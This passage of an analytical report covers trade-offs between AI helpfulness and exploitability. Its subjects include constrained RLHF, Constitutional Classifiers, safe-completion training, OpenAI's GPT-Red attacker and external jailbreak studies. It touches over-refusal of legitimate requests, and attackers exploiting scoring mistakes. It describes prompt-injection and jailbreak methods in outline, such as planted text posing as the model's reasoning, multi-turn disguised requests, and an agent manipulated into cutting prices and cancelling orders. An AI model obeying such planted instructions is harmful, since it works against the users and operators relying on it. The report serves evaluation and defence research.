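where α controls the speed of adjustment. The weight rises while the model is over the limit and falls once it is under. But G comes from the cost model, so a model whose harmful answers escape the cost model's notice will also have a smaller penalty.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, adding new red-team prompts from the second round on. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original, with a rating advantage equivalent to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons. The researchers also tried replacing the adjustable weight with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did less well than the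 adjustable weight.

Alpaca-7B was a weak model with little safety training, so it had room to improve in both respects, which a model already near the best possible trade-off would lack. A limit on average cost also does not rule out exploitability, because a rare prompt that always works for an attacker hardly changes the average. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method called HC-RLHF replaces the average limit with one that holds with high confidence. This protects against an unlucky sample of prompts, but not against an adversary who chooses prompts deliberately.

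### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

Researchers first studied this conflict in classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, devised a task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The classifier has to guess a label from one strong clue, which is right 95 per cent of the time, and many weak clues that each reveal almost nothing. The average of the weak clues predicts the label more than 99 per cent of the time, but an attacker can reverse that average by shifting every clue slightly.

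Suppose a classifier is 99 per cent accurate without an attack, so it gets 1 case in 100 wrong. The strong clue is misleading in 5 cases out of 100. Even if all the errors fall among those, the classifier gets only a fifth of them wrong. When the attacker reverses the weak clues in a case where the strong clue is right, the result looks exactly like an ordinary case of the opposite label with a misleading strong clue. The classifier can be right about the attacked case only if it would be wrong about the ordinary one. It therefore gets at most a fifth of these cases right, and since they make up 95 per cent of the total, its accuracy under attack is at most 19 per cent. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p and the ordinary error rate is δ,

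accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95 per cent accurate with or without the attack. More training data cannot remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because it comes from the task.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into two parts. *Natural error* covers inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. *Boundary error* covers inputs it gets right but that lie so close to the line between two classes that an attacker can push them across. In one of the paper's examples, the classes alternate in strips so narrow that an attacker can move any point into the next strip. The most accurate classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can fool it every time. A classifier that always answers "positive", which corresponds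 to an assistant that refuses everything, is wrong half the time with or without an attack, but no classifier in this example is more robust.

The TRADES training method adds an adjustable penalty for changing the answer when an input changes slightly. A model trained this way classified about 57 per cent of images correctly under attacks with full access to the model, while an earlier review found that other defences reached no more than about 47 per cent.

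Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images do not resemble these constructed tasks. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest image of a different class in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.21 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while attackers in typical experiments may change each pixel by up to 0.031. They also proved that if classes are far enough apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. All four datasets met this condition, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

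Yang and colleagues therefore attributed the loss of accuracy to training methods. Robustly trained networks did much better on their training images than on new ones, and a standard technique against overfitting narrowed the gap for some of them. Limited data may also contribute. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an ordinary one, whatever the training method. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that the loss of accuracy shrank as training data increased, and that extra unlabelled data removed most of it in a toy problem. However, Yang and colleagues' proof that an accurate, robust classifier exists does not show how to train one, and differently labelled images outside the datasets they measured may be closer together.

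Language models face both kinds of loss. Better data can teach a model that a question about which cleaning products not to mix is harmless. But a student and a poisoner can send identical questions about a toxin, like the honest and lying customers with the missing parcel. The distance between the two requests is then zero, so the condition in Yang and colleagues' proof fails.

### Fifty refusals for each attack

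When attacks are rare, even a low refusal rate can block many more legitimate requests than attacks. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attack and the controller refuses 0.5 per cent of legitimate requests. In a million requests, it receives 100 attacks and refuses about 5,000 legitimate requests, or 50 for each attack. If it also stops 95 of the attacks, fewer than 2 per cent of its refusals stop an attack.

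Whether the controller is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack does. If all 95 attacks would otherwise have succeeded, the controller breaks even when a wrongful refusal costs 1.9 per cent as much as a successful attack. For a false refund of £20, the break-even cost is 38p, and turning away a customer probably costs the shop more. For an attack that does £10 million of damage, the break-even cost is £190,000.

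Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons show how the loss of helpfulness can shrink. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen requests and another to screen the model's answer as it is written. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it.

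Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of a protected model and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, it would refuse about 4,400 legitimate requests for each attack it received.

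The researchers then built a more practical version for chemical weapons only. They set its thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while capping false alarms to limit the loss of helpfulness. In an automated test, jailbreaks succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent without the filters. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7 per cent more computation. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the loss of helpfulness mainly affects people with a legitimate interest in the subject. The contestants never attacked this version, so their 3,000 hours of testing don't show how well a system with this low refusal rate resists human attackers.

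Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared Anthropic's own later build of the two-filter design with three successors:

- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the request, because some harmful answers look innocent by themselves.
- The two-stage system sends every exchange through a smaller classifier and passes only about a tenth of them to the larger one.
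- The production system replaces the smaller classifier with a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model has already computed, and combines the scores of probe and classifier for the suspicious exchanges.

A jailbreak is high-risk in the table if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

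| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Traffic refused | Computation relative to two filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The clearest improvement is in computation rather than refusals. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the production system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 2025 paper's 0.38 per cent, but in their own comparison the rate fell only from 0.073 to 0.05 per cent, and the two-stage system refused less than the final one. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, a rate of 0.05 per cent means that at most five users are refused for each attack.

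The evidence on robustness is weaker. If the production system were no better than the two filters, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed during the contest. No contestant found a jailbreak that worked on all the questions against the two-stage system, but experts outside the contest did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The contest result therefore understated how exploitable that system was.

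A jailbreak that gets past the filters may still do less harm if it makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguise requests and answers. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under the other. A success rate that ignores the quality of the answers would therefore overstate the harm.

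### Rewarding a limited answer

A filter can only pass or block an answer, but a model can also give a partial answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a question about igniting pyrotechnics when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different wording hinted at a bad purpose.

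*Safe-completion training* judges the answer instead. One model scores its safety, s, from 0 to 1, and another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Suppose somebody asks how thieves steal cars. Step-by-step instructions might get a helpfulness score of h = 1 and a safety score of s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An overview of well-known methods, with advice on protecting a car, might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the scores multiply, no amount of helpfulness makes up for a safety score of zero, and refusing everything earns little. Useful alternatives count towards h, so the reward also encourages the model to explain a refusal it can't avoid.

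Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, drawn from ChatGPT traffic. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal model's. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the refusal model more helpful 30 per cent of the time; the rest were ties. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated the two models about equally safe, and rated the safe-completion model's safe answers about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale.

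Failures also became less severe. Among unsafe answers to the biological prompts, the grader judged 43 per cent of o3's to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 15 per cent of GPT-5's. This comparison is less controlled because the two models differ in many other ways.

The experiment shows that much of the loss in helpfulness from refusals was unnecessary. The main tests used requests from ordinary traffic rather than from an attacker adapting to the model, so they don't show how exploitability changed. Partial answers could give such an attacker more useful information. The reward scores each answer separately, so a series of individually harmless overviews can all get the maximum score even if they are dangerous in combination.

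### Costs beyond refused requests

Developers usually measure wrongful refusals with benchmarks of harmless requests that look harmful. Because these requests are chosen to be borderline, models refuse them much more often than requests in ordinary traffic. The benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on 7,664 prompts, mostly harmless prompts from such benchmarks, and describes the classic sets as "close to saturated". But models that do well on the older text benchmarks can still refuse too much in other settings. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take audio input, Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 49 per cent of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni 45 per cent. On average, models wrongly refused less often when they also received a written description of the background.

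Refusal counts miss answers that have become worse because the model hedges, leaves out the important step or answers an easier question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) therefore uses a judge prompt with a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a refusal that also blocks safe related requests, with hedged or partial answers at 2. Comparing the helpfulness of two models' answers, as Yuan and colleagues did for their two kinds of safety training, can detect such losses even when both models refuse equally often.

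For an agent, one false alarm can end a long task. If a filter wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of steps, independently of one another, it will interrupt 22 per cent of tasks with 50 steps. If it wrongly stops 0.05 per cent of steps, it will interrupt 2.5 per cent of those tasks. An interrupted task can also be worse than a refused one, for instance if the agent has paid for a flight but not booked the hotel. To measure this loss of helpfulness, evaluators need to count finished tasks, as the PIPETTE experiments did.

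Extra computation slows a system down, but it is often the easiest drawback to accept because the user may not notice it. Developers can sometimes use it to avoid the other drawbacks. Redwood's system did this by generating another sentence whenever its story filter rejected one, and Anthropic's two-stage system uses more computation only on suspicious exchanges.

### Target or constraint

The case for making exploitability the primary target is strongest when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. A developer who only has to keep exploitability under a limit has no reason to continue once the measured figure is low enough, even though a better attacker would probably find more exploits. If exploitability is the target, the developer keeps reducing it to gain a margin against attacks that nobody has tried yet. The developer can still protect users by capping the loss of helpfulness,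 as Sharma and colleagues did with false alarms. That cap is easier to enforce than a limit on exploitability, because ordinary traffic is plentiful and a laboratory can sample it directly, while any estimate of exploitability depends on how good the attacker is.

The strongest argument against this is the risk of obscurity, which grows the harder a developer pushes down one red team's success rate. Ordinary loss also rises faster as exploitability falls. In the earlier example, cutting exploitability from 10 to 5 per cent adds one point of ordinary loss, while cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent adds five. Legitimate users bear that loss even if no attacker ever appears. For a shop that can cancel false refunds, a limit or a modest penalty based on the money at stake makes more sense.

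Minimising exploitability under a helpfulness cap also always selects a version, even if the best one available is dangerous. With a cap of 3 extra points of ordinary loss, the shop gets version B, which fails against 8 per cent of attacks. That rate may be acceptable for refunds, but not for help with a biological weapon, and the formula sets no maximum. A developer can add a separate limit on exploitability that the finished system must meet before release, tested with attackers who took no part in training. If no version satisfies both the cap and the limit, adjusting λ won't help, and the developer has to restrict what the system can do or who can use it.

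## Evidence from deployed systems

OpenAI already trains its released models on attacks invented by another model, GPT-Red. OpenAI calls GPT-Red's training the largest safety run that any developer has documented. Almost all the evidence that training on these attacks made OpenAI's products harder to exploit comes from the company's own tests. Outsiders can attack a released model, but they can't see how the developer trained it or which attacks were held back for testing.

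### How GPT-Red learns to attack

Wallace and colleagues make GPT-Red's practice tasks from ordinary ones that OpenAI already uses in training, such as searching the web, handling email or repairing code. Each practice task has its own threat model, which fixes where the attacker may write, what harm it must cause and what it may see. In a version for the shop, the attacker might control one product review and have the goal of getting the assistant to send out a customer's address. A round works as follows:

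1. The attacker writes text for the place it controls, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the text.
2. The attacker submits one final attack. Programs and language models check it against the threat model, and an attack that breaks the rules earns nothing.
3. The defender continues the user's task with the final attack in place.
4. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does the specified harm. The defender earns one if it ignores the planted instructions and completes the user's task.
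5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The assistant's reward is not the opposite of the attacker's. If the shop's assistant stopped work whenever a review looked suspicious, neither would get any reward, so the assistant can't do well by refusing everything.

In jailbreak tasks, the reward is instead a judge's score of how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. The score does not reward the defender for helping with legitimate requests, so that incentive has to come from the rest of its training.

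The attackers also learned to exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one example, the defender is told not to use emoji, symbols or pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counts a Chinese reply as a failure even if it contains nothing the instructions were meant to prevent. Wallace and colleagues say such tricks are common. Training on them could teach a model to refuse reasonable requests. They can also inflate a model's measured failure rate, since one of OpenAI's benchmarks consists of attacks like these.

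In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested whether the attacker needs to keep learning. They trained a small GPT-5 model against a frozen attacker, against a frozen attacker that could try out its attacks first, and against an attacker that learned throughout. Training against the learning attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. AdvGame's results were similar, but MAGIC's defender resisted jailbreaks better after training with a frozen attacker.

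Later versions of OpenAI's attacker were better than earlier ones against nearly every saved version of the defender, so the two sides don't seem to have cycled through the same strategies. But attackers trained against a single defender often converged on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including GPT-5.5.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI gives no absolute figure, so outsiders can't estimate the cost of training a comparable attacker, though they can for the Go programs.

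### Comparing GPT-Red with human attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on its own copy of a public prompt-injection contest. According to OpenAI's announcement (July 2026), GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human contestants. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the original contest in a paper whose authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI systems.

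Some of GPT-Red's 71-point advantage comes from being able to test and revise its attacks automatically, rather than from its training. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, did about as well as the human contestants when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could query the target.

Gray Swan, which ran the contest, counted a human contestant's attack only if the agent both did the harm and hid it from the user. Across all 13 models, 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.2 per cent. If OpenAI's copy did not require concealment, GPT-Red had an easier task than the human contestants.

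Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Its strength seems to be refining attacks it has already found. In MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, calls it "extremely persistent about drilling down into an attack that it has discovered". It also found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI's researchers, in which planted text passes for the target's own reasoning. Another research group found the same class independently, so people outside OpenAI can discover such attacks even though the company keeps GPT-Red internal.

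GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a live AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 to sell at that reduced price, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had first practised on a close simulation of the agent, which most outside attackers would not have access to.

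The researchers then gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools for attacking a coding agent in ten new scenarios. Both made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This comparison gives better evidence that the training helped, although ten scenarios is a small sample.

### What the training did for GPT-5.6

Reducing what attackers could achieve was one of many aims in GPT-5.6's training. OpenAI trained the model on a wide range of ability and safety tasks, along with prompt injections from GPT-Red. The company doesn't say what share of the training these injections made up or how heavily it weighted them against ordinary usefulness. It had also trained previous models on injections from earlier attackers, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

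Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, so that the test would be harder than the training. They also held out one dataset from each kind of task, and all the coding tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6, which only OpenAI has measured.

| Attacks used in the test | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, on a broad set of tasks | 0.05% |
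| Human attacks recorded in the public contest | 0%, after correcting one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the contest's scenarios | under 4% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks | 11% to almost 50% |

The highest of these figures is nearly a thousand times the lowest nonzero one, so none of them alone is the model's failure rate. The contestants wrote their attacks for older models, so the zero in the second row doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would do against people who could adapt to it. The last row is the best guide to unfamiliar attacks, although grading errors may account for some of those failures.

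The failure rate for new attacks on the contest's scenarios has biases in both directions. Wallace and colleagues point out that they tested the model without OpenAI's other protections, so the failure rate should be lower in the product. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by the same attacker, so part of its low failure rate may come from familiarity with that attacker's methods and may not carry over to other attackers.

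OpenAI's most prominent claim is that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) identifies the earlier model as GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's announcement does not name it. The ratio doesn't show how often the model still fails, since a fall from 60 to 10 per cent and a fall from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent would both be sixfold. It also covers only attacks in messages to the model, not instructions hidden in web pages or files that an agent reads.

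OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not decline, and says it used specially designed tasks to check for over-refusal. Wallace and colleagues list over-refusal among their measures but report no result for it, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra robustness reduced helpfulness.

The researchers also say that robustness remains far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages, and jailbreaks, so the results for prompt injection may not carry over to those.

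### What Anthropic and Google disclose

Anthropic also trains its models, including Claude Opus 5.5, to resist prompt injection, and protects some of them with the Constitutional Classifiers described earlier. VentureBeat reports a 31 per cent hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged. It also warns that developers' published figures can measure different things. One is a robustness score against known attacks on a single part of a product, while another is the success rate per attempt of an attacker that adapted in real time in 129 browser environments.

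Google's documents for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. Google's adversarial tests of the model under its Frontier Safety Framework covered dangerous capabilities but not prompt injection. Google DeepMind later published the figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned earlier. These accounts describe exploitability as something to test for and reduce, but none presents it as a primary training objective.

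In a paper dated 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised two common ways of measuring safety. According to Business Standard, it argues that refusal rates can reward the wrong behaviour. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score but would fail a person who needs sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

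Anthropic also criticizes tests that use a single prompt, because a model may refuse a request at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. In its example, a user plans a romance scam but gradually presents it as helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the purpose. Anthropic proposes that one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

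Under that rule, longer conversations give a model more chances to fail. A model with a 2 per cent chance of a bad answer at each turn will fail 18 per cent of ten-turn conversations and 33 per cent of twenty-turn ones. The number of turns is therefore part of the attack budget.

Anthropic also distinguishes tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour. OpenAI's sixfold figure comes from an observational test, because the two models compared may differ in many ways besides their training on attacks. The experiment with frozen and learning attackers tested causation, but it used a smaller model.

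Cisco's tests support the criticism of single-prompt tests. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco's researchers attacked 15 closed models from five companies. The researchers call the attacks prompt injections, but many seem to be jailbreaks in this report's sense. The table shows the success rates for five of the models, all of which now have successors.

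| Model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, did much worse than Grok against single-message attacks and much better against attacks spread over a conversation. A developer who compared the two only on single messages would choose Grok, which is easier to break in conversation. Smaller differences between models are less certain because Cisco ran about 97 conversations per model (1,456 in total). GPT-5.4's rate of 24.7 per cent, for example, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 17 to 34 per cent.

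A model's settings can also affect how easily it is exploited. When the researchers switched on Grok's reasoning mode, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent.

### Three Claude models tested from outside

Newer models are not always harder to break. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Claude Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two methods on each model. In the tree search, an attacker model wrote several versions of a request and revised the most promising ones in response to the target's answers. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model reworded the request once, without feedback. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models,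 each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that drew any response | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, where the model responded | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
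| Persuasion, where the model responded | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The combined rate fell by half from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1. With 15,652 attempts per model, chance can't explain changes this large. But only half of those attempts were adaptive, and most of the rise came from the non-adaptive half. Persuasion worked about 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, while the tree search worked less than twice as often.

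Franco also distinguished robustness from refusal. Fable 5 returned an empty response, which can't be harmful, to 44 per cent of the attempts. When he counted only the attempts that got a non-empty response, the tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. He concludes that Fable 5's advantage under that attack came largely from declining to respond. Persuasion success rates still differed widely among the three models, so he regards Fable 5.1's result there as a real loss of robustness.

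Which rate to use depends on the question. The rates over all attempts are closer to exploitability, because an attacker who gets no response has failed, whatever the reason. But a lack of response is also a problem if it affects legitimate users, and Franco sent only harmful requests, so his results don't show how often it would. The rates among responses have a different weakness, because the three models did not respond to the same requests. If Fable 5 gave no response to the requests it would otherwise have handled worst, its rate among the rest would look better than it should.

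The last increase is less certain because the attacker also changed. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, using a newer attacker model that may have been stronger. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates by similar amounts and not made the target look safer anywhere, yet the tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent. The newer attacker could still be better specifically at persuasion. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so, and he stands by the direction of the change but not its size.

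The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges' votes a success requires. Opus 4.8 would have the highest failure rate if one or two votes out of five were enough, but Fable 5.1 has the highest when three or more are required. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

Success rates on some subjects were much higher than these averages. The combined success rate reached 45.6 per cent against Fable 5.1 on requests about psychological manipulation, 26.7 per cent against Opus 4.8 on phishing and ransomware, and 21.7 per cent against Fable 5 on misinformation. The rate that matters to an attacker with one goal is the rate for that goal, so the model that is safest on average isn't the safest for every purpose.

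### A public tracker, and why the figures don't form a ranking

In late 2026, Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. Open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 per cent for one of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

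These rates cannot be interpreted without the number of attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 2.3 per cent within 15 attacks would mean about 0.16 per cent per attack, and 94.3 per cent would mean about 17 per cent. Real attacks differ in strength, so these conversions are rough.

Figures from different testers can look alike and still measure different things. Four of the lowest published rates are between 2 and 4 per cent:

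| Rate | Model and tester | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan | Any success within 15 prompt injections |
| 2.7% | GPT-5.4, Cisco | One attack in a single message |
| 2.72% | Fable 5, Franco | One harmful request, after a tree search or a single rewording |
| 3.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | One prompt injection by GPT-Red |

The last figure comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, which notes that many attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 3.8 per cent chance per attempt would become a 44 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. Even then, GPT-5.6 Sol might not be more exploitable than Gemini 4 Argon, because GPT-Red may be a much stronger attacker than the one Gray Swan used. The testers also chose different goals and judges,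 and some tested a model without the filters that protect it in a product. To rank the models, one tester would have to run the same attacks on each, with the same number of attempts.

Each tester also has an interest in the results. OpenAI sells the model whose robustness it measures. Cisco sells security products, and its researchers concluded that companies need protection outside the model. Franco's laboratory develops HackAgent, the open-source attack program he used, so successful attacks are good publicity for the laboratory.

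Gray Swan has ties to several of the companies it ranks. Its announcement of a $40 million investment names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers (Gray Swan, 2026). Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* adds Google DeepMind and xAI, and reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also sells software that blocks harmful answers, which customers have more reason to buy if models look vulnerable. The company says it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, but an Nvidia model still had the worst prompt-injection result.

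### What outsiders cannot check

Attacking a released model does not reveal how much weight its training gave to attacks, and OpenAI has not published that weight for GPT-5.6. Two developers could reach the same failure rate, one by training heavily on attacks and the other by adding a filter to a model hardly trained on them. The filtered model might fail badly if an attacker got past the filter.

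Outsiders also cannot check how closely the held-out attacks resemble those in training, or whether the judge scored them correctly, because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red and most of its attacks private. It has good reasons to do so, since publishing them would help real attackers. An independent tester could inspect the attacks confidentially and publish only the findings.

Discarded versions of a model are also hard to see, and choosing the best of several makes the published failure rate too low. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 500 attacks each, and every version has a true failure rate of 4 per cent. By luck, the best of them will score about 2.7 per cent on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the published rate will be about a third too low. Developers can make such comparisons, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*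 offers them as a private service, with scores for successive versions and for different safeguards. To interpret the published rate, a reader would need to know how many versions the developer tested and whether it tested the chosen one again on new attacks.
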